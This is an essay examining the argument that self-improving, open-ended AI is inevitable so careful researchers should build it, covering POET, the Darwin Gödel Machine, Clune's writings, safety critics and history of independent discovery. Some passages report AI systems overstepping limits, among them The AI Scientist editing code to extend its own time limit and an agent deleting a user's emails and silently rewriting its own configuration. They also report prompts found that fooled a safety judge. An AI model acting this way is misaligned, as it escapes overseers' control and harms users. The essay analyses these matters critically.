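# The argument that AI-generating algorithms are inevitable, so careful researchers should lead

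## What open-endedness researchers are trying to build, and the argument for building it first

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and learnable things without a fixed end goal. Biological evolution is open-ended, and human technology arguably is too. Open-endedness researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to write programs that are also open-ended, and some leading researchers in the field hope that such a program will one day invent better AI than people could design by hand. Some of them also say the work is dangerous. They continue partly because they expect someone to build such systems anyway, and they would rather the builders be careful.

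*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gave a definition of open-endedness that later papers have taken up. A system is open-ended if it is both novel and learnable to an observer who watches it produce a series of artifacts (designs, say, or game strategies) and tries to predict later ones. The observer's expected error in predicting the artifact of time T, after seeing everything up to time t, is e(t, T). The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is some still later T′ with e(t, T′) > e(t, T), so an observer who stops learning at time t will always meet a later artifact that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if seeing more history always reduces the error, so that e(t′, T) < e(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

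A television showing random static fails the test because, once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, nothing it shows is new. A television that somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. The result also depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from it, or for an alien who already knows all of aeronautics.

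### POET, a small example

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program in this spirit. In a two-dimensional cartoon world, a two-legged walker steered by a small neural network has to cross an obstacle course without falling over. The courses vary in stump height, gap width, the size and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. POET generates the courses as well as training walkers on them, whereas most machine learning experiments would keep the course fixed.

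A run starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three operations. First, it trains every walker on its own course. Second, it periodically copies a course whose walker can already reach the end, alters the copy at random, and keeps the new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too easy or too hard. A score of 230 counts as solving a course, and the more novel of the qualifying courses get priority. Third, it tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker whenever another does better on it.

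These transfers turned out to be essential for the hardest class of courses, none of which POET solved with transfers switched off. In one case, the walker on a flat course had learned to shuffle along half kneeling, which works well enough on flat ground, and further training never got it to stand. A copy was moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling but learned to stand up and jump after several hundred rounds. When POET tried this descendant on the original flat course, it did better than the kneeling walker and replaced it. The descendant eventually scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the kneeling gait with the same amount of computation.

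Wang and colleagues also tried to train walkers directly on courses that POET had generated and solved. On three of these, with wide gaps, rugged hills and high stumps, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Because a fall cost 100 points, the walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles and stay there. Training on a graded series of courses from flat ground to the target, with the same computing budget, often worked for the easier targets and failed for the harder ones. The comparison somewhat favours POET, since the targets were courses it had happened to solve, and POET can't guarantee a walker that handles a particular course. But the results support the field's central claim that the stepping stones to a difficult result are often impossible to recognise in advance.

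### AI-generating algorithms and their three pillars

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist and one of POET's two senior authors, proposed in the same year using this kind of search to create intelligence itself. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) contrasts two main routes to general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. On the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then somehow assemble dozens or hundreds of them into a working machine. On the other, they write an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which itself learns how to produce general AI.

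An AI-GA rests on what Clune calls three pillars: a search over architectures, or ways of wiring up a neural network; a search over learning rules, so that the system also discovers how to learn; and the automatic generation of training environments. Clune thought the third pillar was the hardest and the least explored. POET is an early and very limited attempt at it. Its world has stumps and gaps, but it could never produce a door, a game of chess or a mathematics problem. Research on architectures and learning rules had produced more results, as Heaven (2021) reported in *Getting AI to create itself*. A Google group had used automated search to find an image-recognition network that beat the best human designs of the time. A later system from the same group started from basic mathematical operations and discovered, unaided, gradient descent, the most common method for training neural networks.

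Clune had two main reasons for taking the idea seriously. First, in many areas, especially computer vision, learned components have replaced hand-designed ones once there was enough data and computing power. Second, evolution, a simple algorithm with no goal of producing intelligence, produced it once. Evolution needed an enormous amount of computation, so the practical question is how much of that a better algorithm can avoid. Clune thought, with considerable uncertainty, that the AI-GA approach was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first.

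An AI-GA does not have to be open-ended. It could stop as soon as it produced an AI able to pass the Turing test (conversing so well that a judge takes it for a person). An open-ended program could invent new kinds of music forever without producing general AI.

### Recursive self-improvement

The older idea in the background is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones in turn. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a qualification from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky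 that the system has to get better at improving, not only at its tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, provided that each round's gains feed into the next, so RSI does not require a single program that rewrites itself.

An AI-GA need not be recursive either, since evolution produced the human brain without a brain directing the search. But the two ideas fit together naturally, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, including Clune, 2025) describes a system that combines them. It starts with one coding agent, meaning a language model inside software that lets it read, edit and run code. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own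 code to implement it. Every new version that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it is mediocre, because it may turn out to be a stepping stone to a better one. After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, compared with 20% for the original. Variants without the archive or without self-modification did worse. The system improved only the tooling around the language model, while the model itself and the rules for choosing among agents stayed fixed.

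People now often use these terms interchangeably. Clune's *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* treats AI-generating algorithms and self-improving AI as the same thing. He wrote it after co-founding Recursive Superintelligence, a company that announced its plans in May 2026. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the fastest path to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms". Larger laboratories are pursuing a similar cycle of self-improvement by other means. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. Salvaggio cites Anthropic's statement in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code.

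### Why the researchers call this route riskier

Open-endedness researchers themselves worry about safety because the designer of an open-ended system sets the conditions but does not choose what emerges. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. An engineer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but someone who wants general intelligence from an open-ended search rewards something else, such as survival in a simulated world, and hopes that intelligence will emerge. The paper compares this role to regulating an economy. The incentives may fail to capture what the experimenter wanted, including that nobody gets hurt. The agents that emerge may also pursue goals that differ from those incentives, much as humans use birth control even though evolution selected them for reproduction. The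 paper leaves open whether open-ended AI could be controlled. It might resemble fox breeding, which produced tame animals within 30 generations, or the release of cane toads in Australia, which caused ecological havoc and did nothing to reduce the problem the toads were meant to solve.

Clune's 2019 paper adds that success could come abruptly, because someone could combine the right ingredients with enough computing power and find out only afterwards that the combination works. He thought this unlikely any time soon and expected signs of progress beforehand. The values of the resulting AI would also be harder to know. Simulated worlds of ruthless competition might breed deception and violence, and somebody would have a motive to use them if they were, or seemed to be, the faster route. The AI's inner workings would probably be a very large black box, although Clune concedes that conventional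 networks are already so opaque that the difference may not matter. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue that testing gives less assurance than usual, because a system that is novel by definition will go on to produce things less predictable than whatever passed the test. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a self-improvement loop selects only for benchmark scores, each round could amplify a flaw that the benchmark does not measure.

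### The argument in five steps

Clune has several reasons for doing the work anyway, and one of them is that he thinks self-improving AI inevitable. He gets from there to his own participation in two sentences. With the missing steps filled in, the "better us than others" argument runs as follows:

1. Someone will build this technology whatever I decide.
2. If I abstain, someone else will take my place.
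3. That person would be less careful than I would.
4. My joining does not make the outcome worse in some other way.
5. So I should join, or lead.

Step 1, the inevitability premise, is ambiguous. It may mean that somebody will build the technology eventually, or that somebody will build it at about the same time and in about the same way whether or not a particular researcher takes part. The first reading is much easier to defend, but the argument needs something close to the second. Even if the technology would have been built eventually, a researcher whose work brings it forward by three years takes away three years in which everyone else could have prepared.

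Step 2 is about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if you did not. It does not follow from step 1, because a technology may be certain to arrive even if a particular laboratory would never open without its founder. Steps 2 and 3 must also both be true, which is harder than it looks, because someone else must be likely to do the researcher's work but unlikely to do it as carefully. Step 4 covers everything else a newcomer brings, such as money, talent, publicity, methods for others to copy, and a reason for rivals to hurry.

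A cruder version of the argument leaves out step 3. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how some people justify pressing ahead with RSI. They reason that a rival will start it anyway, so staying out protects nobody from the danger and only means missing the benefits. A reckless developer can use this reasoning as easily as a careful one, and it gives nobody else a reason to want whoever uses it to join.

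Even the careful version of "someone will build it" can lead to quite different conclusions. The mildest is that researchers should publish the risks, because society does better to hear about them early. This conclusion requires little more than step 1 and the assumption that the warning doesn't spread the method too much. That assumption is not trivial, since Clune's 2019 paper both warned about AI-GAs and urged more researchers to work on them.

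The case for helping to build also depends on steps 2, 3 and 4, and on some reason to think that building is the best use of a careful person's time. Someone who accepts the inevitability premise could equally go into safety research or regulation.

The argument for getting there first depends on all of this and on three further assumptions. The order of arrival has to matter, the winner has to be able to use its lead to improve safety, and it has to be possible to stay ahead without giving up the care that justified entering. A careful laboratory in second place might still do some good, for instance by developing safety methods that the leader adopts, so a reason to join the field isn't necessarily a reason to try to lead it.

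The main objections apply to different steps of the argument. The objection to step 1 is that it is self-fulfilling, because if enough capable people believe the technology is inevitable and act accordingly, their belief helps bring it about. The objection to step 3 is that advocates seldom make promises that say when they apply, require a real sacrifice and are checked by someone. Without such promises, outsiders have little evidence that these builders would be more careful than whoever would have taken their place. The objection to step 4 is that one more serious competitor can push the others to be less careful for fear of finishing second.

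## What advocates have written: papers and public statements from 2019 to 2026

Among open-endedness researchers, Clune has set out the argument most fully. He used it in his 2019 paper on AI-GAs to help explain why he was publishing a dangerous idea, and again, in different words, in his 2026 essay to help explain why he had co-founded a company to carry the idea out.

### The 2019 paper

Clune limits his ethics section to the dangers specific to AI-GAs. He thinks the question of whether anyone should create general AI at all deserves its own article. He concludes that research on AI-GAs is more dangerous than building AI by hand, and then asks why he would write a paper that tells people about this route, suggests it may be the fastest and urges more of them to work on it.

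He begins by saying he believes technological advances do more good than harm on balance, but immediately adds that this technology is very different and could be an exception. That caveat weakens the point a good deal, since the overall record of past technologies is poor evidence about a case he has just described as unusual.

He also thinks society is better off knowing about the route, including its risks and downsides, because people can then prepare for it. This reason holds whether or not the technology is avoidable, since even a government that wanted to ban AI-GAs would have to know about them.

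Clune discusses inevitability last. He finds it hard to imagine that society would not pursue AI-GAs if they were the fastest path to AI, and he struggles to think of powerful technologies that humanity did not invent soon after it became able to. He relies on what came to mind and does not examine any cases, so historians would need to judge whether the pattern is real. He concludes that "if it is inevitable, then we should be aware of the risks" and start organising to minimise them.

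The argument at this stage is quite cautious. It depends on AI-GAs being the fastest path, which Clune thought likely but far from certain, and the word "inevitable" appears only after an "if". Almost nobody would dispute its conclusion. Elsewhere in the paper he calls for more investment in AI-GAs, but he bases this on his judgement that the benefits of getting general AI sooner outweigh the risks of getting it through AI-GAs.

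Clune also reports that very intelligent people he had talked to at length about the matter thought he should not make the idea public. He doesn't name them or give their reasons. He says the decision was not easy, but he finally thought that raising these issues openly, instead of leaving them to a few experts, was a service to society.

A later passage is in some tension with the claim that AI-GAs are inevitable. Evolution caused an enormous amount of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and Clune worries that an AI-GA could do the same to simulated creatures, if sufficiently complex agents turn out to have feelings. He asks, without answering, whether to ban research into algorithms that produce such suffering and focus on AI-GAs that don't. The question is only worth asking if researchers can turn down one version of a powerful technology. A defender could reply, probably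 correctly, that choosing among routes to general AI is much easier than giving up general AI. But then the claim of inevitability applies to general AI, and researchers can choose whether to reach it through AI-GAs.

### The 2026 essay

By 2026 many people were asking Clune why he worked on self-improving AI given the risks. He answers that he has thought about the question for over a decade and lost sleep over it. He mentions that he co-wrote a paper in *Science* calling on humanity to prioritise AI safety, and that he has advised the American, European and Canadian governments. He tells readers who are worried about safety that he is worried too.

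Clune gives three reasons for doing the work, starting with its potential benefits. He thinks superintelligence could alleviate or even end childhood leukaemia, Alzheimer's disease, the lack of clean water and schooling, and the destruction of ecosystems, which humanity causes because it doesn't know how else to give people what they want. He expects massive disruption along the way and says society will have to rethink how it allocates resources, but he considers the technology likely to be hugely beneficial overall.

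Clune then states, "I believe it's inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI," without the earlier "if" or appeal to history. He concludes that the best thing he can do is work to make the technology as safe and beneficial as possible. He wants the brightest people, especially those who care about safety, to work on it too, though he respects those who would rather not.

His remaining reason is that open-ended methods can make AI safer. He cites three projects that he or his colleagues at the company worked on, including Rainbow Teaming, which searches for many different prompts that get a language model to misbehave. Methods like these find surprising abilities and failures automatically, so that developers can fix them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Clune also co-wrote, collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems surprising their makers. In one, Rainbow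 Teaming was meant to find prompts that would break a model's safeguards, but it instead found prompts that fooled the safety judge, the model that decides whether an attack worked. A judge that is easy to fool is itself a weakness worth finding, but someone still had to notice what had happened. A researcher can also build such tools without trying to build self-improving AI.

Clune's first reason is the benefits, so refuting inevitability would not refute his whole case. He could accept that humanity can refrain from building self-improving AI and still think refraining would be a mistake.

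The two reasons also apply in different circumstances. If self-improving AI will arrive at the same time whatever Clune does, its benefits and most of its dangers will come anyway, and only the difference he personally makes counts for or against his joining. If his work affects whether or when it arrives, the overall balance of benefits and risks matters a great deal, but he can no longer say that it was going to happen regardless. Perhaps the most charitable way to read the essay is as a defence that covers both possibilities: the technology is worth having if it is avoidable, and someone should try to make it go well if it is not.

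Clune compares the benefits of superintelligence with its risks, which is roughly a comparison between having it and never having it, and leaves out the option of building it later. Someone who wanted another ten years of safety research first could agree with him that the technology is inevitable and that its benefits outweigh its risks, but still think he should not be working on it now. His examples of people dying today are a serious reason for speed, but if his company's work would hasten cures, it would probably hasten the dangers too.

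### How much of the five-step argument is in the texts

Neither text contains the whole argument. The table compares them with the five steps.

| Step | Clune, 2019 | Clune, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone will build it whatever I decide | Conditional on AI-GAs being the fastest path | Stated outright, with no date |
| 2. Someone else would take my place | Absent | Assumed |
| 3. That person would be less careful | Absent, though he warns that some people may be tempted by dangerous methods | Assumed: he wants people who care about safety to do the work |
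| 4. My joining does not make things worse in some other way | Partly addressed: he considers the case against publishing | Absent |
| 5. Conclusion | Be aware of the risks and organise | Join the work |

The 2019 version of step 1 is bolder in one respect, because it includes a claim about timing: humanity invents powerful technologies *soon after* it becomes able to. Even if that is true, a researcher could still bring the date forward, because research is what makes humanity able to invent them. In 2019 Clune was discussing AI-GAs in particular, but by 2026 he was discussing self-improving AI in general, which includes the large laboratories' automation of their own research. The broader claim is easier to defend, but it gives less support to working on the open-ended kind, which he had called more dangerous.

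Both texts give Step 2 very little support. In 2019 Clune wrote that tens of thousands of researchers were following the manual path and very few were working on AI-GAs. He recommended the area partly because a researcher there was less likely to get scooped. People in a field where scoops are rare are hard to replace, at least for a while. Seven years later, Recursive's co-founder Richard Socher told Thought Economics that the company expects AI to improve itself with much less human intervention than at any other laboratory. If that is right, other laboratories are not about to do the same, at least for now.

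There is some anecdotal evidence on the other side. Dharna and colleagues describe a paper by an automated research system called The AI Scientist, which proposed a way of studying "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. Months later, human researchers independently published effectively the same idea, in more depth and with better execution. Clune speculated that this was convergent evolution, with people and machines reaching similar hypotheses because they drew on the same existing knowledge. If research generally works like this, individual researchers are fairly replaceable. But one match among the hundreds of papers the system wrote is weak evidence, and Clune did not offer it as a defence of his own work.

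Step 3 rests on the plausible idea that careful researchers should be among those doing the work. Clune doesn't name a less careful competitor or explain why the people who would otherwise do this work would care less than he does. Some of them may well care less, but an outsider can't check that from the essay. Clune does promise that the company will prioritise safety.

Step 4 is missing from the essay. Clune discusses the good and harm that superintelligence might do, but not how one more well-funded company would affect everyone else trying to build it. The 2019 paper comes closer, because in it he considers whether he could do harm by publishing.

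The 2026 essay argues for taking part, but neither text argues that careful people should get there *first*. The emphasis on speed comes from the company's launch claim about the fastest path to superintelligence. Being on the fastest path could be a reason for careful people to lead, but only with extra assumptions about what a leader can do with its lead, which Clune doesn't make.

### Whether other researchers use the argument

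Most of the other texts from the field don't contain this argument. Several look similar at first because they predict that a technology will improve and then say what people should do about it.

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu and colleagues (2024), including Clune, present the system just mentioned, which generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes up the results for about $15 a paper. The risks they discuss range from swamping peer review to accidentally creating a dangerous virus, if someone gave such a system access to a robotic biology laboratory. In some runs, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. They write that its capabilities "will only improve", and conclude that the machine learning community needs to immediately prioritise learning how to align such systems. They say they are sharing the work mainly to show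 what is possible now and hint at what will be possible soon, which is close to Clune's 2019 reason for publishing. They hope to use their method to produce self-improving AI, but they don't defend this by saying that somebody else would do it.

The follow-up papers are similar. Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, expect future versions to overcome many of the current limitations, and conclude that scientists should study the quality of AI-generated research by submitting a small sample of it to peer review, with permission. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports the result. Reviewers accepted one of three submissions to a workshop with a 70% acceptance rate, and the team withdrew it, having decided beforehand to withdraw all three regardless of outcome. They did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists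 had agreed on standards for it. They could easily have reasoned that other people would soon publish such papers anyway, though the stakes were much lower than with superintelligence and they lost little by waiting.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a coding agent that edits its own code. Zhang and colleagues say they discuss safety to raise awareness, particularly as self-improving systems "inevitably become more capable", and they use this prediction to call for more research into developing such systems safely. They justify their own experiment by arguing that the benefits of the research, such as practical methods for controlled and auditable self-improvement, outweigh the risks. They ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, kept a record of every change and found no sign of malicious behaviour. They also say that the work stays within safe bounds partly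 because current models are limited. That was a reasonable point about an experiment in 2025, but it will stop applying as models become more capable, which they expect to happen.

Hughes and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind when they wrote, come closest to arguing for abstaining under some conditions. Their title claims that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI, meaning that if an AI is superhuman in general, it will have to be open-ended, not that open-ended AI is coming. They list ways an open-ended system could go wrong. People might be unable to guide it or understand what it creates, society might fail to adapt in time, and parts that are safe separately might interact badly. They treat solving these problems as a minimum specification, and say that a powerful system which still has them is "not one we should be striving to build". In discussing safety, they use the word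 "inevitable" for the possibility that some failures will be unavoidable, in which case the system should be able to adapt to them.

Clune co-wrote both *The AI Scientist* and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, and he plainly accepts the argument, yet neither paper's safety discussion includes it. Its absence from a paper therefore doesn't show that the other authors reject it, since a safety section with many authors tends to contain what all of them are willing to sign. Still, calling the argument the field's official position goes well beyond what its researchers have written.

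Clune's co-founders have given other reasons in public. Tim Rocktäschel, who wrote the Google DeepMind paper with seven others, refers to the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that he wants Recursive to break through this barrier by fully automating the scientific method, starting with AI research. This is an argument from benefits, and a slightly odd one, since automated science would add even faster to the knowledge that people can't keep up with. His 2024 paper gives a partial answer, that an open-ended system should help human observers keep up with it, but describes this as an unsolved problem. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Open-Endedness and World Models*, Rocktäschel describes open-endedness as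 a shift that the pursuit of superintelligence requires. He mentions neither risk nor inevitability there, which is unsurprising in a short abstract about world models.

Socher is more optimistic than Clune. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI able to write AI could automate the scientific method and so help humanity. In the Thought Economics interview, he also argues that superintelligence favours defenders. If someone used it to design a virus capable of killing everyone, he says, the people who wanted to prevent this would have far greater resources and could use the same technology to make a vaccine against all such viruses. More generally, he argues that if a system has a finite number of weak points and the cost of attacking each one approaches zero, its defenders can try every attack on themselves first and then protect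 against all of them. He therefore thinks that in a world with several superintelligences, the net risk of catastrophe would tend towards zero.

Socher's argument is weakest where it moves from finding weak points to fixing them. Easy attacks help reveal gaps, but closing those gaps may remain slow and expensive. Somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, test it and give it to billions of people, whereas a virus spreads by itself. Socher also mostly addresses worries about people misusing AI. He says it is "totally unclear" why greater intelligence would make a system want to kill everyone, but that doesn't adequately answer Clune's 2019 concern that a badly designed process might produce an AI with dangerous values, whether or not intelligence itself tends to produce them.

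If Socher is right, the "better us than others" argument matters much less. In his view, safety comes from having several superintelligences, most of them in the hands of people who want to prevent disasters, so it matters less whether any particular builder is unusually careful. Clune's reason for joining depends on the builder's care mattering a lot. The company might still be a good idea even though Socher and Clune have different reasons for founding it, but an outsider can't simply add their two arguments together.

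Joel Lehman, who worked on POET and wrote with Clune in 2020 about the safety of open-ended AI, is another co-author of *AI Finds A Way*. In it, Dharna and colleagues write that the stakes "could not be higher", with possible outcomes ranging from the worst fears about AI to unprecedented human flourishing. They ask for independent oversight, cooperation between researchers and policymakers, and a democratic say in which values AI systems follow. They expect AI to keep surprising people, but they don't use that to argue that they should be the ones to build it. The paper came out in August 2026, a few months after Recursive launched, and lists the company as one of Clune's affiliations.

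In the 2019 paper, Clune thanks Kenneth Stanley and Lehman above everyone else, for creative work that shaped his thinking. That doesn't mean that Stanley shares Clune's conclusions about risk. Stanley's best-known argument, from *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, his 2015 book with Lehman, is about how discovery works. As Dharna and colleagues summarise it, pursuing a sufficiently ambitious objective directly tends to mislead, because the stepping stones are hard to recognise, as POET illustrated. If anything, this should make people a little more careful about predicting when a particular ambitious technology will arrive and who will be close to it. It doesn't rule out inevitability, since somebody can eventually reach a goal that is hard to plan for.

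### The case for putting safety first

Sheth and colleagues offer the most developed opposing position from researchers who take open-endedness seriously. They first circulated their paper in 2025 and published it under its current title, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, at a major machine learning conference in 2026. They consider open-ended AI promising but argue that it has distinctive risks that researchers need to address before developing it further. They also argue that existing safety methods, most of which were designed for systems with fixed tasks, are unlikely to be enough.

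They also formalize their point that a passed test offers little assurance about what an open-ended system will create later. Let R(t, T) be the harm that an observer, having learned from everything the system produced up to time t, expects from the artifact it will produce at a later time T. The observer certifies that artifact as safe if R(t, T) ≤ ε, where ε is the maximum acceptable expected harm. Certification fails over time if R(t, T*) > ε for some T* later than T. This is a fairly mild version of the problem, because the same observer makes both estimates and could in principle foresee the danger. It would be worse if the observer's estimate for T* were wrongly low, and the novelty of open-ended systems makes such mistakes more likely.

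As evidence, Sheth and colleagues cite two incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to their own accounts. In one, the agent's working memory filled up, and it lost an instruction to ask for confirmation and began deleting a user's emails. In the other, it scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues accept that such agents are not fully open-ended and describe the incidents as precursors. That seems fair, although ordinary software also deletes things by mistake, and two incidents can't show how common the problem is.

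They also propose a trilemma between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit of its registry of add-on skills found 512 vulnerabilities. This is consistent with a trilemma, but also with a rushed product that could have been made safer with little loss of speed or novelty, so the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable remains more of a conjecture than a result. If the claim is correct, careful people will have serious difficulty leading, because a laboratory that insists on safety while pursuing equally novel systems will be slower than one that doesn't, and will tend to fall behind.

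Sheth and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want to constrain open-ended development broadly, and they agree with Clune that open-ended methods can help with safety research. They want funders to press open-endedness researchers to address safety and to pay for that work, and they want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems. They also want companies to test their oversight mechanisms rigorously and work with outsiders to evaluate catastrophic risks, and they want the public to have a say in deployment. They suggest limiting how much a system's creations can change from one to the next, or keeping its exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. Both measures would somewhat reduce the novelty that makes these systems attractive.

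In 2019 Clune said that AI-GA researchers should stay in constant contact with safety researchers and ideally do safety research themselves. Sheth and colleagues largely agree, but they differ from Clune mainly on who decides when a system is safe enough. In his essay, Clune leaves that decision to the builders' conscience, while Sheth and colleagues want outside auditors involved and want the safety work to come first.

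The two sides have not really debated inevitability. Sheth and colleagues respond to three objections: that open-ended systems may learn to cooperate without outside control, that open-ended methods already make AI more robust, and that safety measures may be ineffective or slow down valuable progress. They don't respond to the objection that someone else will build the technology anyway, and Clune doesn't discuss their proposal in his essay. Most of what they ask for, such as audits and safety funding, would be useful even if Clune is right about inevitability. Their demand that safety come before deployment is harder to reconcile with inevitability, because it works only if someone can make the least careful developer wait.

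## Have powerful technologies always been built? The historical record

In 2019 Clune struggled to think of any powerful technology that humanity did not invent soon after it became able to. Historical cases can count for or against this, but people use the word "inevitable" to make at least three different claims. The weakest is that somebody will build the technology eventually. A stronger one, close to what Clune wrote, is that somebody will build it soon after it becomes possible. The strongest is that it will arrive at about the same pace whatever any one group does. Abstaining is pointless only under the strongest claim, because under the other two a laboratory that stays out may still give everyone else more time.

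In *On Inevitability*, the blogger Fernando Borretti (2026) complains that people go from the weakest claim straight to a decision about the present. He argues that almost anything will happen over the entire future of humanity, and that saying "it will come eventually, so let's build it now" is like saying that since you will die someday, you may as well die today. Borretti suggests attaching a number of years, so that a technology is "10-inevitable" if it is bound to arrive within ten years. Adding a date is an improvement, but the result is still weaker than the claim about pace, because a technology certain to arrive within ten years could arrive in three or in nine, depending on who works on it.

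### Independent discovery

The best evidence for inevitability is that people often discover the same thing independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton extended the argument in 1961 with 264 cases.

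Merton was more cautious about this idea than many people who repeat it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) accepted that if one of several independent discoverers had failed, another would have succeeded. But he pointed out that historians usually know only about the scientists who solved a problem, not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many researchers must work on a problem before it is likely to be solved within a given time. He worried that funders, to avoid duplication, might support only one team per problem. With few enough people at work, he wrote, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

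He also thought that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. On this view, even a genius is replaceable, but replacing one would take many people and might take a long time.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out everything that only one person discovered, so they don't show how common simultaneous discovery is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk per project was about 2.5%. A near-complete record of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 gives a similar figure, 2.9%. Only about 0.02% of American patent applications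 led to a formal dispute over who had invented first.

Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long the world would wait for an idea if a researcher dropped it. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). So if a typical paper had never been written, its idea would more likely than not still be unpublished two decades later.

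Important ideas are different, because more people look for them. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If p is 10% for an important idea (Clancy's illustrative figure, not a measurement), the chance of still waiting after 20 years falls to 12%. This is good support for "eventually" but much weaker support for the claim about pace, since at 10% a year there are roughly even odds of waiting more than six and a half years. A wait of under a year would be more likely than not only if p were above 50%.

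Research also took different directions when scientists could not easily communicate. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics diverged. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might know, but he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematics had gone without those results for decades, even though it was enormous and well funded.

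The most ambitious recent defence of inevitability is by Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, who searched more than 40 million journal articles. They use a measure of how far a paper displaces the older work it builds on,

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ),

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but not its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. A high score means that later researchers stopped needing the older work. If several high-scoring papers displaced the same predecessor, Li and colleagues count them as versions of one discovery. They find that breakthroughs usually come in multiples, as when Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, as well as James Watson and Francis Crick, replaced a mistaken model of DNA with the double helix in 1953.

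This measure probably overstates how many discoveries are independent, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, and the later paper may have drawn on the earlier one. Most problems also attract few discoverers, while a few attract very many. Li and colleagues don't defend the claim about pace. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when they happen.

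Self-improving AI in general is surely in the crowded part of that distribution, since everyone in the industry can see that it would be important. But in 2019, Clune wrote that very few researchers were pursuing the open-ended route to it. Clancy compares human knowledge to a tree whose trunk is robust but whose branches and twigs could have grown in other places. Somebody would probably have tried to automate AI research whatever Clune did, but it is much less clear that they would have used open-ended search, or that they would have tried by now.

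### Restraint that failed

Governments have also broken agreements to restrict technology. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Governments and companies will do things that are widely considered unethical if they think they can get away with it, for example by doing them in secret. The Soviet programme is the leading example of this in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of historical case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI.

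In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Almost all of his colleagues around the world considered this off limits. He did it without vast resources, and hardly anyone outside his circle knew until the girls had been born.

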